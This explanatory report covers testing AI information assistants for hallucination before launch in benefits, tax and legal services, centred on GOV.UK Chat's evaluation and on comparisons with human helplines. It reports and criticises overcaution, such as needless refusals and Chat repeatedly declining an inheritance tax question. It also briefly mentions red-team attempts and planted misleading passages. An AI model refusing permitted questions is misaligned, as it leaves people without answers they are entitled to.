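# Testing information assistants for hallucination before launch in high-stakes services

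## How information assistants answer, and how their answers go wrong

An information assistant is a chatbot that answers questions about rules and services without making official decisions. Some assistants serve the public directly, while others serve advisers such as charity helpline staff. Governments, charities and companies now offer them for benefits, tax, immigration, health and law, where people used to ring an office or read a website. The assistants run on large language models, which are programs that compose text from patterns in their training material. These models sometimes state false things as fluently and confidently as true ones. A hallucination is content stated as fact that is false or that the assistant's sources do not support. Organisations test for hallucination before launch because a wrong answer about a benefit or a legal duty can cost someone money or lead them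 to break the law.

To illustrate the errors, suppose a government pays a heating grant to people over 65 with a household income of up to £20,000 a year. It raised the limit from £18,000 on 1 April. A neighbouring region has its own version of the grant, with a limit of £16,000. In May a woman of 70 asks an assistant: "My pension is £19,000 a year. Can I get the heating grant?" The assistant should tell her that she is old enough and that the £20,000 limit applies to her household's combined income. It should then ask whether she lives with anyone who has an income. She qualifies if she lives alone, but a husband's pension of £3,000 would put the household over the limit.

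### One question, step by step

Most assistants of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): software searches a set of documents for relevant passages, and a language model writes the answer from them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI research tools for lawyers, compares answering with retrieval to using an open book, and answering without it to using a closed one. With retrieval, the model has the relevant text to work from and need not rely on what it learned in training.

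Giving a model documents to answer from can greatly reduce its errors. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three commercial RAG products and a model with no documents on 1,000 short factual questions. The model alone answered about 56% wrongly, and the RAG products 2–3%. All three researchers work for the maker of one of the products, though a rival's product performed best. The researchers had collected one web page for each question, which is much tidier than any government's website, so the same figures should not be expected from an assistant that has to search real guidance.

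The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) has described in unusual detail how its assistant, GOV.UK Chat, works, and the woman's question can be traced through the same steps.

**Routing.** The assistant must classify a message before searching for an answer. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes a language model that sorts messages into categories such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that guidance can answer, then picks a way of responding to each. "Can I get the heating grant?" could be either a request for advice or a question of fact. If the router classifies it as a request for advice, the assistant may decline to answer the woman even though the guidance covers her case. If the router classifies it as a plain factual question, it may pass it on without detecting that a fact is missing. Kowalczyk, in *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*,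 reports from conversation logs of a RAG system on GOV.UK content that going straight to an answer can misread what a person needs and works badly when someone makes several requests at once.

**Searching.** Developers first cut pages into chunks, each of roughly one heading and the text beneath it, as the technical documentation for *govuk-chat* explains. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record that the UK's science and technology department published in October 2025, reports about 100,000 pages split into some 700,000 chunks. Software converts each chunk, and the question, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then picks out the chunks closest to the question.

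If the income limit is under one heading and the definition of a household is under the next, the search may return one without the other. Closeness in meaning is also a poor guide to which rule applies, because last year's page about the grant and the neighbouring region's page will both resemble the right page almost word for word. When Magesh and colleagues asked a legal tool about the "moral wrong doctrine", it relied on a source about moral turpitude, a similar-sounding term with an unrelated meaning. They traced other errors to rulings from the wrong court or rulings that a later court had overturned. Their error rates are for 2024 products, but the causes remain. GOV.UK Chat's developers weight the search results towards current and authoritative kinds of page, and add each page to the index when an editor publishes or updates it. An index refreshed only once a quarter could keep supplying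 the old £18,000 limit until the summer.

**Writing.** The language model now receives the question and the chunks, usually with an instruction to use nothing else, which it does not always follow. For 18 of their questions, Do Rosario and colleagues found that the documents did not contain the answer, so the products should have declined. They asked each of these questions three times. One product answered 53 times out of 54, despite an explicit instruction to decline in such cases; the other two answered 12 times and 9 times. Of those 74 answers, 45 happened to be correct. An ordinary accuracy score would count those 45 as successes, even though they came from the same failure to decline as the 29 wrong ones. The model can also misread the right passage. In one of the legal tools that Magesh and colleagues tested, faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of the hallucinated answers, often when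 the tool had relevant documents. In one case the tool mistook a statement by the defendant for the court's ruling.

**Checking.** Many assistants pass the draft answer through a second model before anyone sees it. According to DSIT, this check in GOV.UK Chat covers tone, quality and whether the draft strays into giving advice. Checking the draft against the retrieved chunks would catch an invented application form but miss an error copied accurately from an outdated page. A check can also be too strict, so that the user gets an apology instead of a good answer.

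**Showing links.** Finally, the assistant lists the pages it used so that the reader can check the answer against them. GDS calls this component "check this answer" in *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024). Links help only readers who open them and know what to look for. If the assistant used the neighbouring region's page, the link leads to an official page that confirms the wrong figure.

### Eight failures

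The table sets out eight ways for the assistant to fail the woman with the £19,000 pension.

| Failure | Wrong answer | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "Yes, if you send in form HG2 by 30 November." | There is no such form and no such deadline. |
| Claim the source does not support | "The grant will not reduce your other benefits," with a link to the grant's page. | The page has nothing on other benefits. The claim may be true, but she cannot confirm it there. |
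| Omitted condition | "The grant is for people over 65, so you can apply." | It leaves out the income limit. |
| Outdated rule | "The limit is £18,000, so your income is too high." | The limit has been £20,000 since 1 April. |
| Another region's rule | "The limit is £16,000, so your income is too high." | That is the neighbouring region's limit. |
| Verdict without a circumstance it depends on | "The household limit is £20,000 and you have £19,000, so you qualify." | She may live with someone who has an income, and the assistant did not ask. |
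| Wrong conclusion from a rule correctly stated | After she adds that her husband has £3,000: "The household limit is £20,000. Each of you is below it, so you qualify." | Together they have £22,000. |
| Needless refusal | "I cannot answer questions about eligibility. Please ring the helpline." | The page gives both conditions, and the assistant could have explained them. |

Invention gets the most attention, but the structure of public rules makes several other kinds of error more likely. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) built a set of 22,066 questions and answers from the UK government's website for *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*. They point out that a single page has to serve everybody, so it may carry one instruction for people under 18 and a further one for those who are not British citizens. An assistant that writes a short personal answer from such a page must decide which conditions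 to keep, and it often lacks the facts to decide.

Missing facts about the person may harm an assistant's answers more than missing documents. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* tests language models on questions about SNAP, the US food assistance programme, whose rules differ by state and sometimes by county. In a June 2026 study, letting the models ask the questioner for details in a conversation raised their scores by about 24.5 percentage points, while letting them search the web raised scores by about 4.5 points.

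Refusal belongs on the list because the easiest way to reduce most of the other failures is to answer less. Declining to answer, or saying that the answer is not known, is called abstention. Majithia and colleagues count it both as a safeguard, since it keeps doubtful information from people whom it could harm, and as a loss, since those people must then find the answer alone. *MAM-AI* (2026) reports this trade-off in a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. When the developers changed the prompt to stop the assistant from deflecting questions, one of their models went from 27 failures by refusal to 7, but its answers that added something the documents did not support rose from 28 to 55. A team that tracks only one of those counts could mistake such a trade-off for progress.

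### Two meanings of "hallucination"

People who sell, build and study these systems disagree about which of the eight failures count as hallucinations. In the narrow sense, a hallucination is something invented, such as a form, court case or web address that does not exist. This definition suits some vendors. Magesh and colleagues describe an executive at Thomson Reuters, a legal publisher, who appeared to use the word only for made-up cases and statutes. They also describe how its competitor LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, a promise that held only in the sense that the links led to real documents. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, the LexisNexis tool cited a real case decided by another judge. Magesh and colleagues therefore count an answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or cites a source that does not support it.

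Public sector definitions of hallucination are often broader. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the UK government's guidance for users, defines it as confidently providing false information. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for German public administration, defines it as "plausible yet unsupported content", which includes claims that may turn out to be true. Some people use the word even more broadly, for any misleading answer.

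Researchers define "hallucination" inconsistently partly because the term's meaning has shifted over time. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers on language software first used it for output that was unfaithful to a given source text. Many began using it for output that is false about the world when large language models arrived, since these often answer without a source text. In the paper's audit of hallucination research from five leading conferences, only 35% of papers defined it as a confident or plausible error.

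A test's result depends on which definition of hallucination it uses. Under the narrow sense, only the invented form HG2 would count against the heating-grant assistant. The definition at the head of this section also covers the outdated limit, the neighbouring region's limit and the unsupported assurance about other benefits. It still does not cover the refusal, or the answer that omits the income limit if every sentence in that answer is true. An assistant that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so readers of a launch report learn very little from a "hallucination rate" unless the report also gives the definition and the rate of refusal.

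### Grounded answers that are unsafe to act on

Groundedness is the degree to which the retrieved passages support an answer's claims. Developers like to measure it because they need only the answer and the passages, but this also means the measure cannot show whether the passages are right. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) points out that an answer can be grounded or correct without being both. If the index still holds an outdated page from March, "the limit is £18,000, so your income is too high" is a grounded answer, and a woman who believes it may miss out on a grant she is eligible for.

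A misleading passage can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), a model answered 91.5% of a set of questions correctly from memory, but only 42.0% when it also received a misleading passage. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, told small models to abstain when they lacked good evidence. The models abstained reliably when the evidence was missing, but when one passage had been edited to support a wrong answer, they still answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Adding a check for conflicts reduced the share of questions answered to 13.3%, but also eliminated many correct answers.

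These were fairly small models, and the strongest current ones may well be less likely to repeat a document's errors on subjects their training covered well. But that would help little with policy questions. A model's training data on the heating grant probably dates from before 1 April, so a model that relied on that data instead of the page would give the old limit. Developers are right to make their assistants follow the documents, but this means a test also has to cover how those documents are chosen and kept up to date.

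Even a true, current and fully grounded statement can mislead. *Building a SNAP LLM eval*, a testing guide from Propel, which makes products for SNAP recipients, gives the example "What is the SNAP asset limit?" Federal policy sets the limit at $2,750, or $4,250 for a household with an elderly or disabled member. But states may choose not to apply it, and by Propel's count only 13 still impose it generally. Someone in one of the other states who has $10,000 in the bank and reads "$2,750" will probably not apply. Propel therefore fails any answer that doesn't say that most applicants face no limit.

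### What makes a service high-stakes

People act on answers about benefits, tax or the law, have trouble noticing when those answers are wrong, and cannot easily undo the loss. Majithia and colleagues call the consequences of such errors "severe, negative, likely invisible". A visitor given the wrong opening hours for a museum wastes an afternoon but finds out at the door. If the assistant wrongly tells the woman that her income is too high, she does not apply, so she receives no rejection letter and has no decision to appeal. She does not complain, and the organisation records her as a satisfied user.

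Testers also cannot assume that users will catch errors. In the user research behind *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat*, some people believed that an answer could not be inaccurate because the information came from GOV.UK, and some believed that they would spot any inaccuracy. Kim and colleagues argue that a confident error is more dangerous than a hesitant one because it gives the reader no cue to check. The harm can be hard to undo. A claimant may miss a deadline for good, and a family may have spent a payment before the government asks for it back. An employer who breaks the law by following a chatbot's answer has still broken it. A wrong answer's severity is the harm that follows if a person acts on it, and it varies enormously between answers that a simple accuracy score would count the same.

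People disagree about what should decide whether such an assistant launches. One view, close to the practice of the Government Digital Service, is that developers should measure accuracy and the other qualities of a good answer, improve the system until the scores are high enough, and then release it to gradually larger groups while watching for problems. Another is that scores mean little on their own, and that the assistant should launch if people do better with it than with the help they get now. Supporters of this view can point to state SNAP offices, where callers routinely wait more than an hour, according to Vals AI. A third view is that the most harmful errors should decide, so an assistant that still makes them should not launch even if nearly all its other answers are correct. The standard example is New York City's MyCity chatbot for business owners, which gave answers that would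 have led them to break the law, such as that they could take a cut of their employees' tips, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

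## The case for measuring accuracy and releasing gradually

Nobody can check every answer an information assistant might give. People can ask GOV.UK Chat about any combination of its pages, in any words, and the model may phrase its reply differently each time. People who favour measurement and gradual release therefore grade samples of answers, and do so again after each change to the system. Releasing the assistant in stages keeps early mistakes from reaching most people and supplies real questions for the next round of tests.

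GOV.UK Chat is the obvious case to examine because GDS measured its accuracy and released it gradually over almost three years, and published findings as it went, including some unflattering ones.

### The 2023 experiment

GDS built its first prototype in July 2023. It tested the system in five phases, each lasting a couple of weeks, and used the data from each phase to decide on the next, according to GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). Only insiders took part in the first three phases. Colleagues from across government tried to make the system misbehave (red teaming), and experts compared its answers with the GOV.UK pages it had retrieved. A dozen users tried it in the fourth phase, and GDS invited 1,000 people to the fifth.

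Of the 157 survey responses that GDS analysed, nearly 70% rated the answers useful and just under 65% expressed satisfaction. But when experts graded a sample of answers, they found them less accurate than GDS requires for GOV.UK. The system also hallucinated a few times, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. These problems arose partly because the system processed whole pages instead of chunks, which could leave it unable to answer when a page was long, and partly because it used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is very weak by current standards.

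GDS went back to development. A team that relied on its survey might have launched, and later results suggest this would have been a mistake. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that after a pilot in the GOV.UK app two years later, 73% of survey respondents found Chat useful and 64% were satisfied. Those figures are almost the same as in 2023, although graded accuracy had risen a good deal in between. The comparison is loose, since the later survey seems to have had only 45 respondents, from a different group of users. Still, people who ask a question because they do not know the answer will have difficulty judging whether the reply is accurate.

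### Six criteria for a good answer

Before improving Chat, the Government Digital Service chose six criteria for judging whether it had improved. The table applies them to the case of the woman who asked about the heating grant.

| Criterion | What GDS requires | An answer that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer keeps strictly to the GOV.UK content retrieved. | It assures her that the grant will not affect her other benefits, which no retrieved passage supports. |
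| Relevance and answer rate | Chat addresses the question and deals correctly with questions outside its scope. | It explains how to insulate a loft, or declines to answer. |
| Factual accuracy | Every fact checks out against GOV.UK. | It gives the income limit as £18,000. |
| Factual completeness | The answer includes all the necessary details. | It omits that the limit applies to the whole household. |
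| Reliability | Chat performs and answers consistently. | It gives her one limit in the morning and another in the afternoon. |
| Reputational safety | Chat limits the risks from inappropriate or inaccurate content. | It offers an opinion of the minister who set the limit. |

Each change to Chat had to improve at least one of six criteria without harming the others. Much of the rule's value comes from checking for harm, because a team that tracks all six has a fair chance of noticing a trade-off like the one in the Zanzibar medical assistant, where fewer refusals came with more unsupported answers.

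None of the six criteria measures severity. Giving the wrong closing time for a helpline would count as one failure of factual accuracy, and so would wrongly telling the woman that her income is too high. Reputational safety comes closest to measuring harm, but its name suggests harm to the government rather than to her. The method could include a seventh criterion for severity, so this is a gap in GDS's published list more than an objection to measurement.

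### Testing each change

GDS evaluates Chat in three ways: automated tests, manual review and live monitoring.

Automated tests come first because developers can repeat them after every change. GDS's software for this, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, usually tests one component at a time. To test the router, for example, a developer supplies a file of messages, each with its expected category. The software runs the messages through Chat and compares the results with the expected categories. If the router passes and the final answer is still wrong, the developer knows to look at the search or the writing.

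Whole answers are harder to compare, since two good answers may share hardly any wording. GDS therefore pairs each test question with a reference answer, which it calls an "ideal answer", and uses a language model, known as a model judge, to do the grading. DSIT's transparency record lists four qualities that the judge measures: factual precision, factual recall, relevancy and groundedness. Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that are correct, and factual recall is the share of the necessary facts that the answer includes.

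Suppose the ideal answer to the woman's question contains four facts: the minimum age, the £20,000 limit, that the limit applies to the household's combined income, and that she therefore needs to count the income of anyone she lives with. Chat replies that the grant is for people over 65, that the limit is £20,000 and that she must apply by 30 November. The deadline is invented, so two of Chat's three claims are correct and precision is 67%. Chat has supplied two of the four facts she needs, so recall is 50%. If a developer gets Chat to stop inventing deadlines, precision rises to 100%, but recall stays at 50% because the answer still omits the two facts that would tell her to count her husband's pension.

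The team used these measures to test a long list of changes. It reviewed every type of document on GOV.UK to decide how to weight search results. It began sending each chunk to the model with a description of its page and the headings above it, so that a sentence about "the limit" kept its context. It also rewrote the model's instructions, partly to make the model reason in steps before answering. The Government Digital Service says the changes to the writing stage significantly improved accuracy and completeness, though it gives no figure for any single change. One of its main lessons is to be willing to abandon changes that do not work.

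Another of its rules is that improvements must work across all topics, so developers may not patch the answer to a particular question. This keeps the test score meaningful, because a patch would raise the score on one test question without improving the answers to the hundreds of other ways to ask it. But if reviewers find one dangerous answer and nobody can think of a general remedy, the rule leaves the team without a quick fix.

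Manual review covers the kinds of error that automated tests miss because nobody thought to include them. A benefits specialist, for example, may spot one while reading real conversations. Content designers and subject experts from GDS and other departments read conversation logs and grade answers. Departments also have a web version of Chat for their own testing, which *Support GOV.UK Chat* describes. Red teams, including one from the UK's AI Security Institute, attack the system.

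Once the public has access, software monitors live conversations and flags possible problems for staff to review. It can look for unsupported claims or an odd tone, but it has no correct answer to compare with because nobody has written one for a question a user has just typed. GDS uses *govuk-chat-monitoring* to identify "unintended responses", but keeps the code private, so outsiders can't judge how much it catches.

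### The web and app pilots

In the web pilot, which began on 7 November 2024, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. GDS scored 1,084 question-answer pairs by hand, about one question in 22, along with 419 whole conversations. It also watched 99 people attempt five timed tasks each, and had 15 others keep a diary of their use for a week.

In the pilot, some people phrased their questions in ways that Chat could not answer with confidence, and sometimes they got no answer at all. GDS responded by enabling Chat to ask a clarifying question. A test set could easily have missed this fault, because people who write test questions usually know the subject and name the grant they mean, while a member of the public may type "heating money". This is a strong reason to admit real users before the scores are as high as anyone would like, provided that the group is small and knows it is taking part in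 a test.

The second pilot, in the GOV.UK app in October 2025, was much smaller, so access to Chat did not widen at every step. According to DSIT, GDS limited it to 2,000 users and planned to withdraw access after four weeks. 641 people asked 2,670 questions. GDS used the app pilot to examine what it had changed since the web pilot. It reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions (those covered by published government guidance), which was half the number asked and a far larger share than in the web pilot.

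GDS also tested simulated versions of Chat at four speeds with 144 participants, who were more satisfied when answers came faster. Chat itself took 10.7 seconds on average to answer. GDS kept the slower system because it ranks accuracy above speed, though a less patient team could easily choose speed instead. Showing the start of an answer while the model writes the rest would shorten the wait, but Chat checks each finished draft before releasing it, so the team would first have to redesign some of its safety checks.

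Across the two pilots, users tried 508 times to trick Chat into inappropriate or harmful replies, and its safeguards blocked every attempt. That is good evidence on reputational safety, but it has little bearing on whether Chat correctly answers an honest question about a pension.

### What the 90% covers

GDS reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics, so the share of inaccurate answers fell by more than half. Chat now answers 88% of in-scope questions.

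The starting figure is less certain than the final one. *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Lord Vallance (2024), put accuracy in the November 2023 test at 80%, and GDS has not explained how this fits with the earliest benchmark of 76%. The two figures may come from different samples or different grading standards. A score can rise because the questions get easier or the graders more lenient, even if the assistant has not changed. If both the 76% and the 90% rest on about a thousand answers, the rise is far too large to be due to chance, but GDS does not give the sample behind either figure. Better models, better searching and three years of corrections make a real improvement very likely, though its exact size is uncertain.

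Assessors rate an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. GDS says that "inaccurate" answers often address only part of a question, so the remaining 10% of answers are not necessarily false. In some of these cases Chat may have worked as intended, since GDS designed it to give a partial answer where GOV.UK does not contain a complete one.

Some partial answers can do harm, however. An answer that leaves out the helpline's number delays the woman by a minute, but one that leaves out the income limit may lead her to claim money that she later has to repay. GDS's criteria separate accuracy from completeness, and according to DSIT's record, manual reviewers assess the two separately for the team's internal estimates. The published score combines them. People outside government have only the word "often" to indicate how many of the failures were false statements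 and how many were omissions.

The accuracy score and the answer rate should also be read together. If the 90% applies only to questions that Chat answered, which seems likely, about 79% of in-scope questions received an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90). About 9% received an answer that fell short, and 12% received none. The unanswered questions are probably less worrying than the 9%, because people who get no answer can still look elsewhere, but the service did not help them.

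Comparisons of Chat with other systems are hard to verify. In October 2025 the transparency record described Chat as "beating industry standards". By March 2026 GDS was calling Chat's scores "in line with industry benchmarks" and higher than those of widely used consumer assistants on government questions. Neither account names the benchmarks or the rival assistants. Outsiders cannot rerun the comparison either, because GDS has not released its test questions and ideal answers. It is reasonable to withhold some, since a public test set can end up in a model's training data and inflate its scores. But GDS could still release a sample, with the grades, so that others could judge how strict the marking is.

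### The launch and after

On 26 March 2026 GDS opened Chat to all users of the GOV.UK app without publicising it. This soft launch let the team watch people use Chat in ordinary conditions, check that the safety measures worked and see which topics it handled badly. Over the next seven weeks more than 7,800 people asked more than 15,000 questions. GDS then announced the official launch on 14 May in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The app had 563,000 registered users that month, according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026), so under 2% of them had tried Chat by then.

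Each wider stage of a release makes rarer errors more likely to appear. An error that occurs once in 5,000 answers would probably not appear among the 1,338 questions reviewed in the app pilot, but 15,000 answers should contain about three. Someone still has to recognise the error, and a user who believes a wrong answer will seldom report it. GDS says that performance in the soft launch matched the pilot's, but gives no figure and does not specify which measures it compared.

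GDS has not published a pass mark either. Its accounts of the pilots and launch do not state what accuracy Chat had to reach, or which kinds of error would have stopped the release. GDS describes findings that gave it confidence to go ahead, which suggests a judgement across many measures. There is a case for this approach, because a single threshold can lead a team to focus too narrowly on one number, and 90% on a strict standard may be better than 95% on a loose one. But a team that sets no threshold in advance can decide after seeing the results that they are good enough, and GDS was under some pressure to launch. GDS's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) reports that Chat became one of the Prime Minister's "AI Exemplars" in July 2025, three months before the app pilot began. GDS could have addressed both concerns by setting a minimum for each of its six criteria and publishing these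 minimums before the pilot.

An outside evaluator would also help. Shortly before the soft launch, Baroness Lloyd (2026) told Parliament in a written answer, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, that the government assesses Chat through "structured user testing and independent evaluation". She did not name the evaluator or give a score. The AI Security Institute's published role in the work covers attacks and misuse, not whether the answers on tax are right.

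The accuracy a service needs depends partly on how many people will rely on it. The government hopes that Chat will relieve its helplines, and Trendall cites its estimate that some call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, up to half of them about things Chat could handle. If Chat took on 50,000 questions a day at 90% accuracy, 5,000 answers a day would fall short of GDS's standard. The same rate would have produced fewer than 270 such answers during the four weeks of the app pilot. An accuracy level that is tolerable in a pilot may be too low for a service that replaces a helpline, so a team that widens access in stages has reason to raise its pass mark each time. For now the government has kept the helplines open, and Chat directs people to official tools such as the maternity pay calculator, according to the press release *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*.

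Few results have been published since the launch. GDS's *GOV.UK app* (2026), an update from July, reports that thousands of people are using Chat and that the app has passed 600,000 downloads, but it gives no new accuracy figure. Neither does the government's roadmap page for the app, which looks ahead to 2027. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that tax specialists at the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group found Chat helpful for pointing people to guidance but possibly limited in accuracy. GDS's guidance for users, *About GOV.UK Chat*, still called the tool experimental when GDS last updated it, six days before the soft launch. The guidance also advises people to clear old messages when they change the subject, because this makes answers more accurate. A score based mainly on short exchanges could therefore overstate how accurate Chat is in actual use.

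The 90% score will not stay valid for long in any case. GDS plans a new version for March 2027 that will hold longer conversations, guide people towards more complete answers and display each answer as the model writes it. This requires changes to how the model works and to the safety checks, both of which affect accuracy. GDS's own rule is to measure every change, so it will have to test the new version's accuracy again.

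## The case for comparing the assistant with the help people get now

People who favour comparison judge an assistant against what its users would otherwise do. Some would ring a helpline or see an adviser. Others would search the web, ask a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, or give up. A score of 90% does not show whether the assistant leaves people better off than these alternatives. If a government withholds an assistant because one answer in ten falls short, people still face the errors of the existing services, and some get no answer at all.

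Help from a person is often hard to get. *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026), a survey of 3,014 people by AdviceUK, a UK network of free advice services, found that 31% of those who had sought free advice had failed to get it, were still waiting or had waited over a month for at least one problem. In a separate survey of AdviceUK members, 51% of the 188 that responded had turned clients away in the past year because they lacked capacity. AdviceUK is campaigning for more funding, but official US figures show a similar problem. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, received 48.1 million calls in the 2026 filing season and its staff answered 9.9 million, according to its internal ombudsman, the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026).

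For many people, the alternative to an official assistant is already another chatbot. In AdviceUK's survey, 35% of adults had used a general AI tool for a problem such as money, benefits, housing or the law. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, found that such tools were generally accurate on government questions but gave a "long tail" of significantly wrong answers. An official assistant that gave fewer wrong answers could therefore help even people who would never have phoned a helpline.

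### What a refusal costs

Propel's treatment of refusals follows from this view. When planning tests for its own SNAP assistant, Propel considered penalising a refusal much more heavily than a general benchmark would, because a client who gets no answer may wait an hour on hold for the SNAP agency. When it compares general-purpose models, Propel may tolerate a refusal if a wrong answer would do serious harm. A product team can set its own penalty because it knows who its users are and where they will turn next, while a benchmark needs a standard that most experts accept.

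Propel counts "contact your eligibility worker" as a safe fallback, and wants models to lean towards a human expert when a question is ambiguous. The right penalty for a refusal also depends on the helpline, because a refusal does little harm in a state where the agency picks up in two minutes and a great deal in one where it rarely picks up.

Flanagan, a writer for the consumer organisation Which?, asked GOV.UK Chat how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate. Chat declined three times, and again when Flanagan rephrased the question. GDS might class this as correct behaviour, since it designed Chat not to give advice, but in a comparison with other help it counts as no answer.

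### How accurate human help is

Ian Murray, then the UK minister for digital government, told The Times that GOV.UK Chat was "much more accurate than the human context", according to *The model is not the service* (2026), Bearing & Course Advisory's commentary on the launch. However, neither GDS's account of the pilots nor DSIT's official record gives an accuracy figure for human help. DSIT lists "no comparable legacy process" for Chat, although the UK government's launch announcement presents it as an alternative to waiting on hold. DSIT does report that users found Chat faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK, and comparable to its search engine, but this is evidence of convenience rather than accuracy.

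Accuracy figures for British helplines are hard to find. In October 2026 an MP asked how the government monitors the accuracy of what the contractor G4S tells callers about Carer's Allowance, a benefit for unpaid carers. The minister's reply, in UK Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026), describes training and call monitoring but gives no accuracy figure.

Better evidence comes from Canada and the United States, where auditors pose as members of the public. Auditors made 167 calls to Canada's tax agency between February and May 2025 and asked general questions, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). They also graded recordings of 153 real calls. The table gives the share of accurate answers.

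| Subject | Auditors' calls: general questions | Real calls: general questions | Real calls: questions about the caller's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tax | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business tax | 54% | 80% | 71% |

In calls about individual tax and benefits, agents were much better at looking something up in a caller's account than at explaining the rules. An information assistant can only explain the rules, so it is fair to compare it with the agents' results on general questions, where they did worst. But only about a fifth of the calls that agents answered were general, so even an assistant that beat the agents on every general question would be no use to most callers.

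The auditors' questions were probably harder than the ones callers usually ask, which may explain why agents did worse on them. The figures for general questions in real calls are also uncertain, since they probably come from only about ten calls per subject.

American results vary just as widely. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, made 91 unannounced visits to walk-in tax centres in 2025. According to TIGTA's *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate Guidance* (2026), 30 visits produced no proper help: security guards refused entry nine times, two centres had closed unexpectedly, and 19 visitors got only a brief reply that was incomplete or wrong. In the other 61 visits, staff answered incorrectly 28 times and correctly 33 times, so 36% of all visits ended with a correct answer.

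Those visits do not give a national error rate, because TIGTA chose centres that its staff could reach. It also used only three questions, and 20 of the 28 wrong answers were about how to recover your share of a joint refund that went towards your spouse's old tax debt. Earlier audits used more questions and found higher accuracy. IRS staff answered 67% of 250 questions correctly in 2004, according to *Taxpayer Experience at the Taxpayer Assistance Centers Could Be Improved*, and 66% of 196 in 2005, according to *Customer Accuracy at Taxpayer Assistance Centers Showed Little Improvement During the 2005 Filing Season*. In another audit, TIGTA staff posing as taxpayers got accurate answers to every question.

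Recordings of real calls again give a better impression. For TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues When Calling Certain IRS Telephone Lines* (2026), auditors listened to 200 calls, mostly from lines that deal with people's own accounts. Callers received inaccurate information in 14 of the calls, and 22 calls dropped, ended early or never reached the department the caller needed.

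An organisation's own accuracy figures can be too high to serve as a baseline. The Canada Revenue Agency had reported accuracy and quality rates above 87% since 2019. The Auditor General's staff reviewed a sample of the agency's call evaluations and found one call that an evaluator had marked accurate after checking a single answer, although the agent's other answers were wrong.

The Canadian auditors also put six questions to Charlie, the tax agency's rule-based chatbot, which answered two correctly. Other public AI tools answered five correctly. Morrison (2025), writing for The Canadian Press, reported that taxpayers were more likely to get an accurate answer from the chatbot than from an agent. That holds only if we compare Charlie's 33% with the agents' 17% on individual tax. Charlie's questions covered all three subjects, and the agents averaged about 42% across those. Six questions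 are also far too few to measure Charlie's accuracy, which could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 78%.

### Running a fair comparison

In a fair comparison, evaluators put the same questions to the assistant and the helpline. They can draw these questions from the helpline's records, in the proportions in which people ask them. The mix of topics matters because GDS's 90% covers everything from driving licences to pensions. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group tried Chat on a small sample of tax questions for *New GOV.UK chatbot*, and the results suggested lower accuracy, so comparing the 90% with a tax helpline's score would be misleading.

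Each question needs a short profile of the person asking. For the heating grant, the profile would give her age, her pension, her region and her husband's income. One tester rings the helpline while another types the same opening question into the assistant. Both testers reveal the other facts only when asked, so the adviser or assistant gets credit for asking.

An editor then puts all the answers into one plain format, removing greetings, names and links without changing the substance. Experts grade each answer against the same reference answer without knowing where it came from. The editing will not completely hide the source, since people tend to ramble on the telephone and chatbots often write in lists. Evaluators can check how well it worked by asking the graders to guess the source of each answer.

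Evaluators count every attempt, including unanswered calls and refusals. They set a limit, perhaps an hour, after which the caller hangs up, and record how long each attempt takes. The Canadian auditors' general enquiry calls averaged 50 minutes, including 33 minutes before an agent picked up. Official waiting times are a poor substitute. Accounting Today's *IRS inaccurately reported short wait times* recounts that the IRS claimed average waits of about three minutes while millions of callers could not reach a person.

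Finally, the organisation decides how much less accurate the assistant may be than the helpline. As with any pass mark, it should set this margin before it sees the results. Some margin is reasonable because people benefit from an assistant that answers within seconds and at night.

Suppose evaluators ask both services 400 questions about the heating grant and allow the assistant's accuracy to be up to 5 percentage points lower.

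| Result | Helpline | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 238 | 288 |
| Wrong answer | 42 | 64 |
| No answer | 120 | 48 |
| Accuracy of the answers given | 85% | 82% |
| Correct answers as a share of all attempts | 60% | 72% |

The assistant's answers are about 3 points less accurate, which is within the margin. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with these results, runs from about 9 points worse to 3 points better. The test has therefore not shown that the assistant meets the standard, and the evaluators need more questions.

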